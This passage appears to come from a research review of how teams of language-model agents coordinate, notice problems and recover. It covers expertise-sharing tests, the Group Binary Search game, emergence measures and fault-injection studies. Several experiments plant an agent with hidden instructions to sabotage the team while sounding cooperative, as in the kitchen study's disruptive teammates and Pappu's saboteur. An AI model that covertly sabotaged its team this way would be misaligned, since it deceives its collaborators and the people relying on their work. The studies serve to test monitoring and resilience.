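The system in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* comes closest to Wegner's idea. It keeps a profile of each agent's specialities, estimated skill at different types of task, past collaborations and overall success rate. It updates the profiles after each task and uses them to divide up new work. But the ablations, which varied one part of the system at a time, tested where memories are stored and how often the system condenses them, so they don't show how much the profiles contribute. In the ablations, private memories scored slightly higher than shared ones (49.4 compared with 48.6), perhaps because agents with different jobs have little use for one another's experiences.

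Pappu and colleagues ran the most informative test so far. They separated two reasons a team may do worse than its best member: it may fail to identify the expert, or it may identify them but fail to use their expertise. Teams of four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team who the expert was.

In three exercises from research on human groups, one agent received all the expert information. Telling the team who the expert was made no real difference in two of them. In the exercise about survival at sea, the teams' errors were 56% larger than the expert's when they weren't told and 59% larger when they were. In the third exercise, which involved choosing a student president, telling the team reduced the excess error from 99% to 74%. So even teams that were told who the expert was did much worse than the expert.

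Analysis of the discussions suggests compromise as an explanation. In the Moon and student-president exercises, teams did worse the more often non-experts proposed a middle position. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. But compromise also meant that one member who was trying to sabotage the ranking did little damage. In the refund shop, compromise could protect the group from a confident agent that blames expired cards, but it could also dilute the payment agent's correct diagnosis.

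Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it. Their results on standard AI benchmarks are less clear. In these tests, the teams combined different models, and the expert was the model that did best on the particular question. The last column of the table, calculated from the scores they report, shows how much of the gap between the team's performance and perfect use of its best member closed when the researchers named the expert.

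| Benchmark | Team not told | Team told | Perfect use of the best member | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 55% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 79.0% | 75% |

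On three of the five benchmarks, telling teams who the expert was closed more than half of the gap, so not knowing whom to trust was a large part of the problem there. The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% is for teams that did not know who the expert was, and the largest loss for teams that knew was about 24%. The survival and election exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

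The contrast with people is also less certain than it looks, because Pappu and colleagues did not run human groups under the same conditions. They relied on earlier studies in which human groups matched their best member once they knew who it was.

These experiments don't establish whether agents can build up transactive memory over time, because the team either was told who the expert was or had to work it out within a single discussion. A more direct test would let the agents work together on many tasks and then swap the private records of two specialists without telling the others. If the group keeps track of who knows what, agents should at first send requests to the wrong specialist and then switch to the one who now has the relevant records. If they continue to choose by job title, the group has only the roles that its developer assigned.

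### Looking for team cognition in the interaction

All these approaches look for knowledge that agents hold or can retrieve. In their 2013 theory of interactive team cognition, Cooke and colleagues argued instead that team cognition is an activity, not a property of the team or a product of its work. In their view, researchers should therefore study it at the level of the team, in the setting where the work takes place. Adding up what individual members know would miss the most important part.

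On the interactive view, the team's thinking in version C of the refund shop is the whole sequence of steps from the recorded complaints to the new division of work. Whether all five agents could explain the limit afterwards matters much less than whether each piece of information reached an agent that could use it and whether that agent responded in time.

The analyst would then record who passed information to whom, how long it took to have an effect and whether these patterns changed after a disruption, instead of asking each agent what it believes. The records of a system like LATTE are well suited to this, because they show when an agent discovered a subtask, who took it on and when the lead reassigned it. The analyst would also have to count reading from and writing to a shared record as interaction, because message counts alone would miss it. LATTE teams sent 20.4 messages per task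 and peers without a graph sent 34.8, but the graph carried much of the coordination that the peers had to put into words.

Two human teams that Lindley and colleagues studied show why a record alone can miss what a team does together. In the first, scientists had an AI agent ask them structured questions about a planned analysis. Three members once gave different answers to the same question and settled the matter by talking, but not all such discussions were recorded in the files the agent used later. In the second, a machine-learning research team, members believed between meetings that they were pursuing the same goal while their interpretations of it slowly diverged. Lindley and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a team builds an understanding, acts on it, drifts and has to rebuild it. They present these cases as illustrations and have not yet tested the framework they derive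 from them.

The interactive view fits the team-level condition well, but agents can interact smoothly while relying on an outdated picture of their situation. In version B, the two checking agents steadily influence each other through the notes file, and their coordination may look excellent even as their checks get shorter. An analyst would still need to find out whether the interaction carries information about the changed situation and whether the group's response depends on it. One way to test for dependence is to interrupt a link, for example by withholding the payment agent's message about the declined refunds in one copy of the group. If the coordinator divides the work in the same new way without the message, that exchange was not part of how the group solved the problem.

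## Do agent groups adapt as groups, or do their members only keep changing?

Withholding a message can show whether one agent's information changed what another agent did. But members of a group can also affect one another without exchanging messages, because each responds to results that the others helped to produce. The game Group Binary Search isolates this kind of influence, and two studies have used it to test whether language models act as a group under these conditions.

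### A game without communication

Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 50 and never sees the other players' numbers. The software compares the sum with a hidden target, which stays the same until the game ends, and gives every player the same feedback. With directional feedback, players learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, while with numerical feedback they also learn by how much. Roberts and Goldstone published results for human groups in 2011.

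A person searching alone for a hidden number can halve the remaining range with each guess, using the binary search that gives the game its name. This method fails in a group. Suppose the target is 60 and three players each choose 25. They learn that their total, 75, is 15 too high. If each player subtracts 15, the new total is 30, which is 30 too low. If each then adds 30, the total is 120, which is 60 too high. Every player corrected in the right direction both times, but the group's error grew from 15 to 60.

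The group could succeed if each player subtracted 5, or if one player subtracted 15 and the other two kept their numbers. The players must reach one of these solutions without agreeing on it. In some games, they also can't all choose the same number. For example, they can't reach a target of 61 that way, because three equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of three.

Every member receives the feedback as a cue, and the result belongs to the whole group. A series of games can also show carry-over, because a group that has learned how to divide corrections among its members should need fewer rounds in later games. But the game is a poor test of whether a group notices an unexpected change, because the only thing that changes between games is the target, and the players know it will.

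### Do the groups get better with practice?

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared the human groups with groups of language models. They ran 18 sessions, matching the human ones in group size and targets. Six sessions had two players, six had three or four, and six had between six and 17. Each session had ten games, alternating between directional and numerical feedback. A game ended when the group hit the target or after 15 rounds.

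The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025 and since superseded. Some groups had to answer directly, and others were told to think step by step first. For each session, the researchers fitted a line to the number of rounds the group needed in its five games of each type. A slope of −1 means the group needed one fewer round with each successive game. The table shows the average slopes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

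| Players | Directional feedback | Numerical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.91 (−1.34 to −0.43) | −0.57 (−1.12 to −0.04) |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | −0.39 (−0.97 to 0.19) | 0.02 (−0.61 to 0.61) |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 0.31 (−0.09 to 0.70) | 0.27 (−0.28 to 0.84) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, step by step | 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.52) | −0.22 (−0.77 to 0.29) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | −0.21 (−0.94 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.17 to 0.99) |
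| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 0.07 (−0.54 to 0.70) | 0.89 (0.33 to 1.52) |
| Llama 3.3, direct | −0.07 (−0.52 to 0.42) | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.48) |
| Llama 3.3, step by step | −0.19 (−0.73 to 0.31) | 0.00 (−0.67 to 0.66) |

With directional feedback, human groups needed about three and a half fewer rounds in their fifth game than in their first. No group of models clearly improved. Among the models, the interval excludes zero only for Gemini 2.0 Flash groups with step-by-step prompts and numerical feedback, which got worse.

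The flat slopes have two possible causes besides a failure to learn. First, an unsolved game counts as 15 rounds, so a group that never solves one has a slope of zero even if it is getting closer. Llama 3.3 with direct prompts solved none of its 45 numerical games in groups of four or more. Second, some groups had less room to improve. In directional games, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step prompts averaged 6.7 rounds with two or three players, compared with 9.3 for people, and 7.6 rounds in medium-sized groups, compared with 10.8 for people. So a group of agents can outperform people at this game without showing any sign of learning from one game to the next.

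Lack of information doesn't explain why the agents didn't improve from game to game. Each agent's context contained all its own guesses and the feedback on them from every previous game in the session. The agents didn't share these records, but human players had no shared record either.

In one published example, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus began the tenth game of a two-player session by reviewing its nine earlier openings and found that it had always chosen 25. It reasoned that about 38 would be a sensible opening with two players and a target between 51 and 100, but then chose 25 again "for consistency". If both players open with 25, their total of 50 is below every possible target, so they waste the first round. In the examples from the other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 also opened the tenth game with 25.

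To save space, the researchers kept only the numbers from the step-by-step answers and deleted the reasoning. An agent that worked out a better opening in game three would not have seen that conclusion in game four, although the record still held the data behind it. The experiment does not show whether the same models would have improved with a notes file for their conclusions.

### Overreacting and switching

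Maini and colleagues also measured how strongly each group reacted to numerical feedback by comparing the error in one round with the change in the group's total in the next. A reaction slope of −1 means that the group corrected the error exactly. Human groups averaged −0.77, so they corrected about three quarters of the error. The models averaged −1.39, so they overcorrected.

If a group reacted with the same slope s every time, its error would develop as follows:

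next error = (1 + s) × current error

If a total is too high by 20, the error shrinks to about 5 in the next round and then to about 1 with the average human slope. With the models' average slope, the total is next too low by about 8, then too high by 3, and then too low by 1. The models' errors change direction every round and shrink more slowly, but they still converge. Errors would grow only if the slope were below −2.

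The models' average therefore explains less than it seems to, and the differences between models are more informative. Medium-sized groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash with step-by-step prompts had a slope of −1.92. By the same formula, an error of 20 would switch direction each round and shrink only to 18, then 17, then 16, leaving the group still far off after 15 rounds. Those groups solved three of 25 numerical games. Small groups of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had a slope of −1.02, nearly a perfect correction, and solved all 44 of their games.

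A group's overall reaction also depends on how many members react, and people and models differed more sharply in this. As human groups got closer to the target, more of their members kept their previous number, especially in the larger groups. Nearly all the models changed their number at first, and at the end most model groups were still switching much more than people did.

Among people, 4% of players in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large ones kept the same number for an entire numerical game. No agent in any model group did this. Keeping the same number helps because fewer players then have to coordinate their changes. If 17 players learn that their total is two too high and each subtracts one, the total ends up 15 too low. If only two of them subtract one and the other 15 keep their numbers, the group hits the target.

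Nobody assigned these roles in the human groups. This division of labour looks like team-level adaptation, but we can't tell from the counts alone why a player stayed put. Some may have understood that the group needed fewer people to move, and others may just have lost interest. Either could help the group, but only the first would come from an updated understanding of the situation.

The obvious remedies did not work for the models. In one variant with small groups, the researchers told the agents the group's previous total and advised them to develop a consistent role and to react less if the others seemed to be reacting too much. With this help, the groups needed more rounds in five of six comparisons. Mixing three different models made the agents behave less alike, but the mixed groups solved none of their 45 numerical games with four or more players, so differences between members don't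 guarantee that they will complement one another.

Training did reduce the switching. Maini and colleagues trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same prompt many times and the training strengthens the answers that score best. An agent could earn a reward only if it kept its previous number and gave a reason that a second model judged coherent. The agents almost never kept their numbers at first, but did so nearly every time by the end of training.

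The versions from the middle of the training often solved the most games and needed the fewest rounds. A group keeps overshooting if everyone always moves, and stays where it began if nobody does. But the reward did not depend on whether staying helped the group, so the training taught the agents a habit, not how to judge when it is useful. The researchers had made that judgment themselves, much as the operator did in version A of the refund shop. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants the group to score better.

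### When is a group more than its members?

Stable players and small corrections are visible in what individual members do, but they don't establish whether the group has structure that studying its members one at a time would miss. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Riedl used information theory to test for such structure in Group Binary Search.

The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a clue that reveals the result provides one bit of information, while an irrelevant clue provides none.

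Riedl's "practical criterion" takes the information that the group's current state gives about its next state, and subtracts what each member's current behaviour gives about it separately:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

V describes the whole group, and X₁ to Xₙ describe its n members. In Riedl's experiments, V was the difference between the group's total and the target, and each X was the difference between one agent's guess and an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's state predicts its own future better than the sum of the members' separate predictions.

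Two small cases show how the score works. In both, two agents choose 0 or 1 in every round. In the first case, the group signal is the exclusive-or of their choices, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each choice on its own looks like a coin toss, but a pair that differs now will also differ in the next round, and a pair that matches will match again. The current signal therefore provides one bit of information about the next one, enough to predict it perfectly. Either agent's choice alone provides zero bits, because the other agent could have chosen either value. Subtracting the two agents' zeros from the signal's one bit gives a score of 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

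Now suppose both agents always choose the same value and keep it from round to round, so the group signal is that value. The current signal again gives one bit of information about the next, but so does each agent's choice. The score is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Information theorists call the first pattern synergy, because the information is available only from the parts together, and the second redundancy, because each part carries the same information. A group can have both, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives an example in which one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy cancel out. In a version with the two agents, each choice would have two digits, one that both agents share and one that follows the exclusive-or pattern. The group signal then provides two bits and each agent's choice provides one, so the score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and an analyst could wrongly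 conclude that the group had no structure.

| Pattern | Group's information about its future | Each agent's information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | +1 |
| Identical choices | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Both at once | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

The problem gets worse with more agents. Ten agents that all make the same persistent choice score 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, explain that when all n members share information, the formula subtracts it n times, although once would be enough. Their first correction adds it back n − 1 times. The identical pair then scores 0 instead of −1, the ten identical agents also score 0, and the pair with both patterns scores +1. *Greater than the parts* (2021) describes simple measures of this kind as sufficient criteria, so a positive score is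 evidence of structure beyond the parts, but a negative score does not rule it out.

Burke and colleagues' psychological theory treats similar mental models as a requirement for adaptation, but the practical criterion gives a lower score to a group whose members all carry the same information. If all five refund agents learned of the payment provider's limit and responded to it in the same way, an analyst could predict the next day's backlog from any one of them, and the formula would subtract that prediction five times.

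The conflict is only partial, because Riedl's measure uses what agents do, not what they know. If all the refund agents know that one of them handles large refunds, this shared knowledge lets them do different things that fit together. Shared understanding lowers the score only when it makes the members behave alike.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that redundancy is also useful because it makes a system robust, whereas the failure of a single part can destroy synergy. If two refund agents can both read the provider's status field, the shop can lose one and still find declined payments. Riedl and Rosas argue that a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task, and that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundancy. This standard is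 hard to meet for agents that all run on the same model.

### Three prompts, 600 groups

Riedl's main experiments used GPT-4.1 in groups of ten, with directional feedback only. The agents did not know how many others were playing. Riedl compared three prompts and ran 200 groups with each:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, a job and a personality, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
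- The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to adjust one's own guess to complement theirs.

To find out what kind of structure a group had, Riedl compared the real data with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. The group's total stays the same, but an agent that always guessed high no longer does. If the real data score higher than the shuffled data, the structure depends on which agent made each guess, which suggests stable roles.

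The second shuffle changes the order of events but not the agents' identities. In the main text, Riedl describes it as keeping each agent's own course while disrupting the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, however, the shuffle moves blocks of two rounds together for all agents, so guesses from the same round stay together and mostly the longer sequence is lost. Passing this version shows that a group's history matters, but it is weaker evidence that the group's members adjust to one another.

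On the practical criterion, the corrected scores were above zero with all three prompts. The evidence was extremely strong for the plain and persona prompts and much weaker for theory of mind (p = 0.02). However, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The result became highly significant when Riedl combined the p-values of many groups, both across all 600 and within each set of 200, which can happen if many groups lean slightly in the same direction. A company with one group of agents could not rely on this test to find out whether its group was more than a collection of agents.

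The theory-of-mind groups did better on other measures. Their agents differed more consistently from one another, and the current guesses of any three agents gave significant information about the group's next error, whereas this information was close to zero with the other two prompts. But a third agent added almost nothing to the information from the best pair, so Riedl attributes the groups' stability to alignment between pairs and not to a more complex joint pattern. The theory-of-mind prompt therefore made the groups most cohesive but produced the weakest evidence of synergy on the practical criterion, as expected, because that criterion subtracts whatever members share.

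A second synergy test gives less stable results. It measures whether two agents' current guesses together predict their next guesses better than either agent's guess does alone. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed each agent's trend over time, the plain and persona groups passed this test and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead removed the pattern that simple agents would produce by following binary search, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second correction stricter because it excludes structure that arises when agents follow the same feedback. That is a good argument, but the finding should be given limited weight because it reverses with the choice of correction.

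The prompts also made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups hit the target, so a group's internal pattern can change substantially without a detectable benefit. Riedl found some evidence of an indirect link between internal pattern and success. Neither synergy nor redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). This agrees with the view that members need both a common aim and complementary contributions. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

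Each of Riedl's groups played only one game, so the experiment could not detect carry-over. A positive score also doesn't establish that a group assessed anything because, as Riedl notes, very simple systems, including agents that learn by trial and error, can have this kind of structure. The measure is best treated as evidence about the team-level condition, and it needs to be combined with evidence about cues, updates and benefits.

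Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, which newer models have since overtaken. The smaller Llama solved at most 14% of its games because its groups kept alternating between too high and too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest success rates, from 60% to 75%, but its combined result on the practical criterion was not significant (p = 0.66). Groups can therefore perform well without a high score for group structure, and vice versa.

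Qwen3 agents had a different difficulty. When 8 had been too low and 9 too high, they often failed to see that the other players' guesses had changed in between. Some went over the contradiction repeatedly without settling on an answer. Others suspected that the rest of the group was changing its guesses, and often used the word "oscillating" in their written reasoning, but this fairly accurate picture did not lead them to a useful response. Riedl got the games to run more reliably by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Maini and colleagues trained the same behaviour into their agents, so in both cases it came from outside the group.

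### What newer experiments add

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either study on the leading models of 2026. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) is the closest repetition of the game, but it used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. Ten agents played six games for 20 rounds each, and the researchers controlled how many of the others' past choices each agent could see.

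In the number-guessing game, groups did better when their members could see more of one another's guesses. The agents tended to imitate what they saw, which is surprising because the game seems to reward differences. Perhaps agents that move towards their neighbours' guesses make smaller jumps and overshoot less. The scoring may also matter. Ilami and Heydari measured how close a group came to the target and how soon, and copying can bring a group close without producing an exact hit.

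The same influence did damage in a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund or keep its money. Groups did best when no agent could see the others' choices. With more information, the agents copied one another's low contributions. Each agent's behaviour depended on what it had seen others do, so each group was clearly more than ten separate players. But the habit that spread was a bad one, as with the shorter checks in version B of the refund shop. Ilami and Heydari caution that they tested a single model and that other models may not imitate in the same way.

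Group effects can also depend on the group's size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction can magnify individual models' biases, create new ones or overturn a model's own preference, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A developer who tests one refund agent, or a group of three, may therefore learn little about how a group of ten would behave.

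Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at choosing different actions from their own copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a single round without communicating, and told each model that its partner ran on the same model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is a standard game-theoretic equilibrium for players who choose independently and 1 is the best joint result. In games where both players gain by choosing different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

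This is the ability the agents in Group Binary Search seemed to lack, but it may not extend to larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with two teams of two or three agents, in which most of the small models fell below the equilibrium once each agent had three actions. GPT-5.6 Luna and the other leading model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, were left out of these games because of the cost. The two-player result is also less impressive if the agents knew which of them was Player 1, since they could use that alone to decide who should do what. The paper describes the agents as Players 1 and 2 in one place but says elsewhere that they had no such index.

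Anthropic's simulations of group programming tested larger groups of recent models. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of proposed code changes merged into the shared project fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them. Newer models closed most of theirs, and Sonnet 5 agents had a high acceptance rate while also sharing code directly with each other. These differences between generations are large enough that the flat learning curves from 2024 and 2025 should not be assumed to describe current agents. But the simulations compared models over a 12-hour run, and a group of Sonnet 5 agents that finishes more of its work has not necessarily learned anything it would use in the next project.

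## Does noticing a problem lead an agent team to recover from it?

To see how a team responds when something goes wrong, researchers have to create a problem and watch, because comparing how much work different models finish doesn't show this. The most detailed experiment of this kind gives a team one member that damages the work while sounding cooperative, and it measures separately whether the team notices the problem and whether it recovers.

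### A kitchen with one disruptive cook

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) uses a simulated kitchen in which four agents make onion and tomato soup. Player 1 fetches onions and Player 2 fetches tomatoes. Player 3 chops them and takes the slices to a pot, and Player 4 cooks and serves the soup. An episode lasts 180 seconds and allows at most 250 actions, and the score is the number of soups served. The agents can message one another at any time, but the cooking doesn't stop while they talk.

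In three quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to be one of these disruptive teammates:

- The Reneger promises to do one thing and then does another.
- The Misallocator does its own job but also takes over other players' tasks, and calls this efficient if anyone objects.
- The Disruptor keeps to its role and its word, but leaves food on random empty tables instead of at the station that needs it next.

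Each type misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps, so frequency probably doesn't explain why some types did more damage than others. Messages from teammates could not change what Player 2 did, so the team could recover only by working around it.

Heo and colleagues also varied how closely the other three agents monitored their teammates. With the weak prompt, they told the agents to find the bottleneck and ask the player responsible for that job to deal with it. With the strong prompt, they told the agents to name the player at fault, state the problem and give one corrective instruction. They ran 30 episodes for each combination of three kitchen layouts, four versions of Player 2 (including a normal one) and the two prompts, for a total of 720 episodes.

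### Naming the culprit is easier than diagnosing the problem

The researchers then coded the messages in the 270 disrupted episodes with the weak prompt. They recorded whether each message blamed Player 2, whether it described the problem or only demanded action (a distinction from Burke and colleagues' 2006 theory), and who was supposed to act. The table shows how many episodes contained at least one message of each kind. Teams with a normal Player 2 served 7.4 soups on average.

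| Disruptive teammate | Soups served | Named Player 2 | Name and diagnosis in one message | Name, diagnosis and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 6.0 | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 97% | 31% | 13% |

Teams named the Disruptor most often but recovered from it least. After the agents first mentioned trouble, their rate of serving soup rose clearly with the Reneger, less with the Misallocator, and not reliably with the Disruptor. Recovery therefore followed the share of episodes in which teams diagnosed the problem rather than the share in which they named it.

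The messages suggest how teams could recover even though so few messages contained an instruction. In 48.3% of the correction messages about the Reneger, the speaker changed its own plan instead of telling Player 2 what to do. In one Reneger episode, an agent told Player 2 that the tomatoes were already in the pot and said it would go and serve. This corrected the team's picture of the kitchen and covered for the unreliable teammate. Covering of this kind is the backup behaviour described in the 2006 theory.

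In 64 of 90 episodes with the Disruptor, the agents made the same request at least twice without adding any information. When they described the kitchen, they tended to report that an ingredient was missing but not that Player 2 had left it on the wrong table several steps earlier.

The high naming rates are weak evidence that the agents had noticed anything about Player 2. The agents had instructions to address one player by name whenever they raised a problem, and each had only three teammates to choose from. Because the researchers coded only disrupted episodes, we can't tell how often agents would have blamed a normal Player 2. When a program detected signs such as stalled pots and repeated targets, it also prompted an agent to speak without giving the reason. The agent therefore had to work out what was wrong, but didn't have to decide when to look for a problem.

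Diagnosis and recovery are correlated, both within each type of disruption and between types. The published averages imply that teams that named the Reneger without diagnosing the problem served about 4.8 soups, while teams that did both served 6.4. The figures are 5.9 and 6.4 for the Misallocator, and 4.6 and 5.0 for the Disruptor. But this doesn't show that diagnosis causes recovery, because some layouts may make both diagnosis and cooking easier, and the Disruptor's damage may be harder both to trace and to repair.

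Timing could also exaggerate the difference. No team can serve soup in the first few seconds, so every team's rate starts at zero and then rises. Agents first mentioned trouble after about 45 actions with the Reneger and the Misallocator, but after 77 with the Disruptor. When agents detect trouble earlier, more of this ordinary rise happens afterward and is counted as recovery.

The experiment gives some evidence on the cue, update and benefit conditions. It can't show carry-over, because Heo and colleagues don't report anything passing from one episode to the next. Player 2 misbehaves from the first second, so there is no earlier performance against which to measure a drop or a recovery. The experiment also doesn't establish dependence, because the researchers didn't vary the diagnosis itself.

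### What happens when researchers supply the diagnosis?

An experiment with unreliable colleagues comes close to varying the diagnosis. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang et al. (2026) gave a main agent 1,000 problems it could solve only by asking other agents for facts from their private records. In one version, a colleague's first reply is about the wrong thing. For example, the task requires a job candidate to have passed a background check in March, but the colleague reports that he failed one in April. If the main agent asks again about March, it gets the right answer.

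Models that did similarly well with reliable colleagues differed widely when a colleague sent a plausible reply about the wrong month. The share of problems solved fell from 98.7% to 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 96.7% to 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol did not follow up in more than half of these episodes, yet it still solved 97.4% of the problems when the colleague failed to reply to the first request. A missing reply is easier to notice than a plausible reply with the wrong information.

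The researchers then tested what kind of help six open-weight models needed. They stopped each run after the faulty reply and gave one of four hints: that some reply needed fixing, which reply it was, what was wrong with it, or what to do about it. As the hints became more specific, four of the models approached the accuracy they had with reliable colleagues. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below theirs even when the researchers told them what to do. A general warning in advance that some colleagues might be unreliable had almost no effect, changing accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points when one colleague was at fault.

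This is stronger evidence than the kitchen correlation, because the researchers changed only the hint. It suggests that a specific diagnosis, but not general suspicion, can lead a capable enough model to recover. But the main agent did all the assessing and its colleagues only answered questions, so the result provides little evidence about the team-level condition.

An agent can also understand the situation correctly and still not change what it does. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this in a two-player cooking game. They paired a language-model agent with a trained program that switched between jobs, such as chopping and plating, during the game. In an open layout, a standard agent correctly identified its partner's current job 78% of the time. But at 41% of the decision points where it was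 right, it started or continued something that didn't fit that job, often because it was still following an old plan.

Goel and colleagues built a version of the agent that interrupts its plan when the partner's actions contradict its expectations. This version was barely better at identifying the partner's job (79%), but the share of poorly matched decisions fell to 20%. The update condition and the dependence condition therefore need separate evidence.

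### The price of false alarms

If teams fail because they don't diagnose problems, stronger monitoring should help. In the kitchen, the strong monitoring prompt raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups with the Disruptor and from 5.0 to 6.5 with the Misallocator, but made no significant difference with the Reneger. When nothing was wrong, it cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0.

Heo and colleagues read the messages and concluded that the agents had mistaken ordinary delays for a teammate's failure. Every correction interrupted both the agent that wrote it and the agent that had to respond. In a normal kitchen, most of these delays would have resolved without a correction.

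Whether the stronger prompt is worthwhile depends on how common disruption is. Suppose a share p of episodes has a Disruptor and the rest are normal. The strong prompt gains 2.1 soups in the first kind and loses 3.0 in the second, so it pays only if

2.1 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above 0.59. A team would need a Disruptor in about three of every five episodes before this much vigilance paid for itself.

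The strong prompt's benefit to teams with a Disruptor is also less certain than its harm to normal teams. The comparison of prompts uses 30 pairs of episodes per condition. Elsewhere, the paper reports weak-prompt averages of 7.4 soups for normal teams and 4.7 for teams with a Disruptor, based on 90 episodes each. Against those averages, normal teams would still make 2.4 fewer soups with the strong prompt, but teams with a Disruptor would make only 0.1 more. The strong prompt also listed broken promises, role takeovers and badly placed items as possible causes, so it gave the agents part of the diagnosis.

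*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in groups of agents that answer questions. The agents first answer independently, and a controller can then reopen the discussion. In one setting, 49 of the 172 groups that began with a wrong majority (28.5%) ended with the right answer, but 18% of the groups that began with a correct majority ended with a wrong one. At these rates, the controller does more good than harm only if the first majority is wrong more than about 39% of the time, so it could easily make a strong group less accurate.

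Goel and colleagues' agent avoids some of this effort by reacting only to a clear contradiction. With one group of partners in the open layout, it interrupted its plan twice per episode and scored 1,533 points, while an agent that reconsidered every ten steps interrupted its plan 43 times and scored 1,490. Scores varied by hundreds of points between episodes, so the two did about equally well. With another group of partners, the agent that reconsidered more often scored higher (515 compared with 337). Selective interruption therefore saved effort reliably but didn't reliably improve results. A group that reacts to everything will also react to real changes, so a test of adaptation needs false cues as well as true ones.

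### Recovery without noticing

Some teams withstand a fault because of how their members are connected, whether or not anyone notices the fault. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent introduce errors into a team's work. They tested six existing systems with older models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) on four kinds of task, from programming to translation. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller drop to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one.

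Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the reverse when they dropped, delayed or altered messages during a run. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The number of routes by which evidence reached the deciding agent may help reconcile the two results. In this study, the worker's evidence reached that agent by two routes in flat teams but only one in hierarchical teams. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from runs in which the handover of evidence was disrupted but the second route still worked. Both experiments suggest that a team is safer if whoever makes the final decision has more than one source.

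A spare route is valuable, but using it isn't adaptation, because the developers built it before the fault occurred and the agents didn't have to change what they did. Some recoveries through repetition aren't adaptation either. In one set of web tasks, agents repeatedly looked up tables as part of their normal work. Of the 110 runs that lost one result, 82 later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that received no further table failed.

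Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete records showed no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing and zero when the message with the evidence never arrived. Without any sign of failure, agents may have no reason to try something else. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes teams that kept submitting answers but had no way to learn that these were wrong. In 84.5% of the failed runs with one model, the team gave the same answer throughout.

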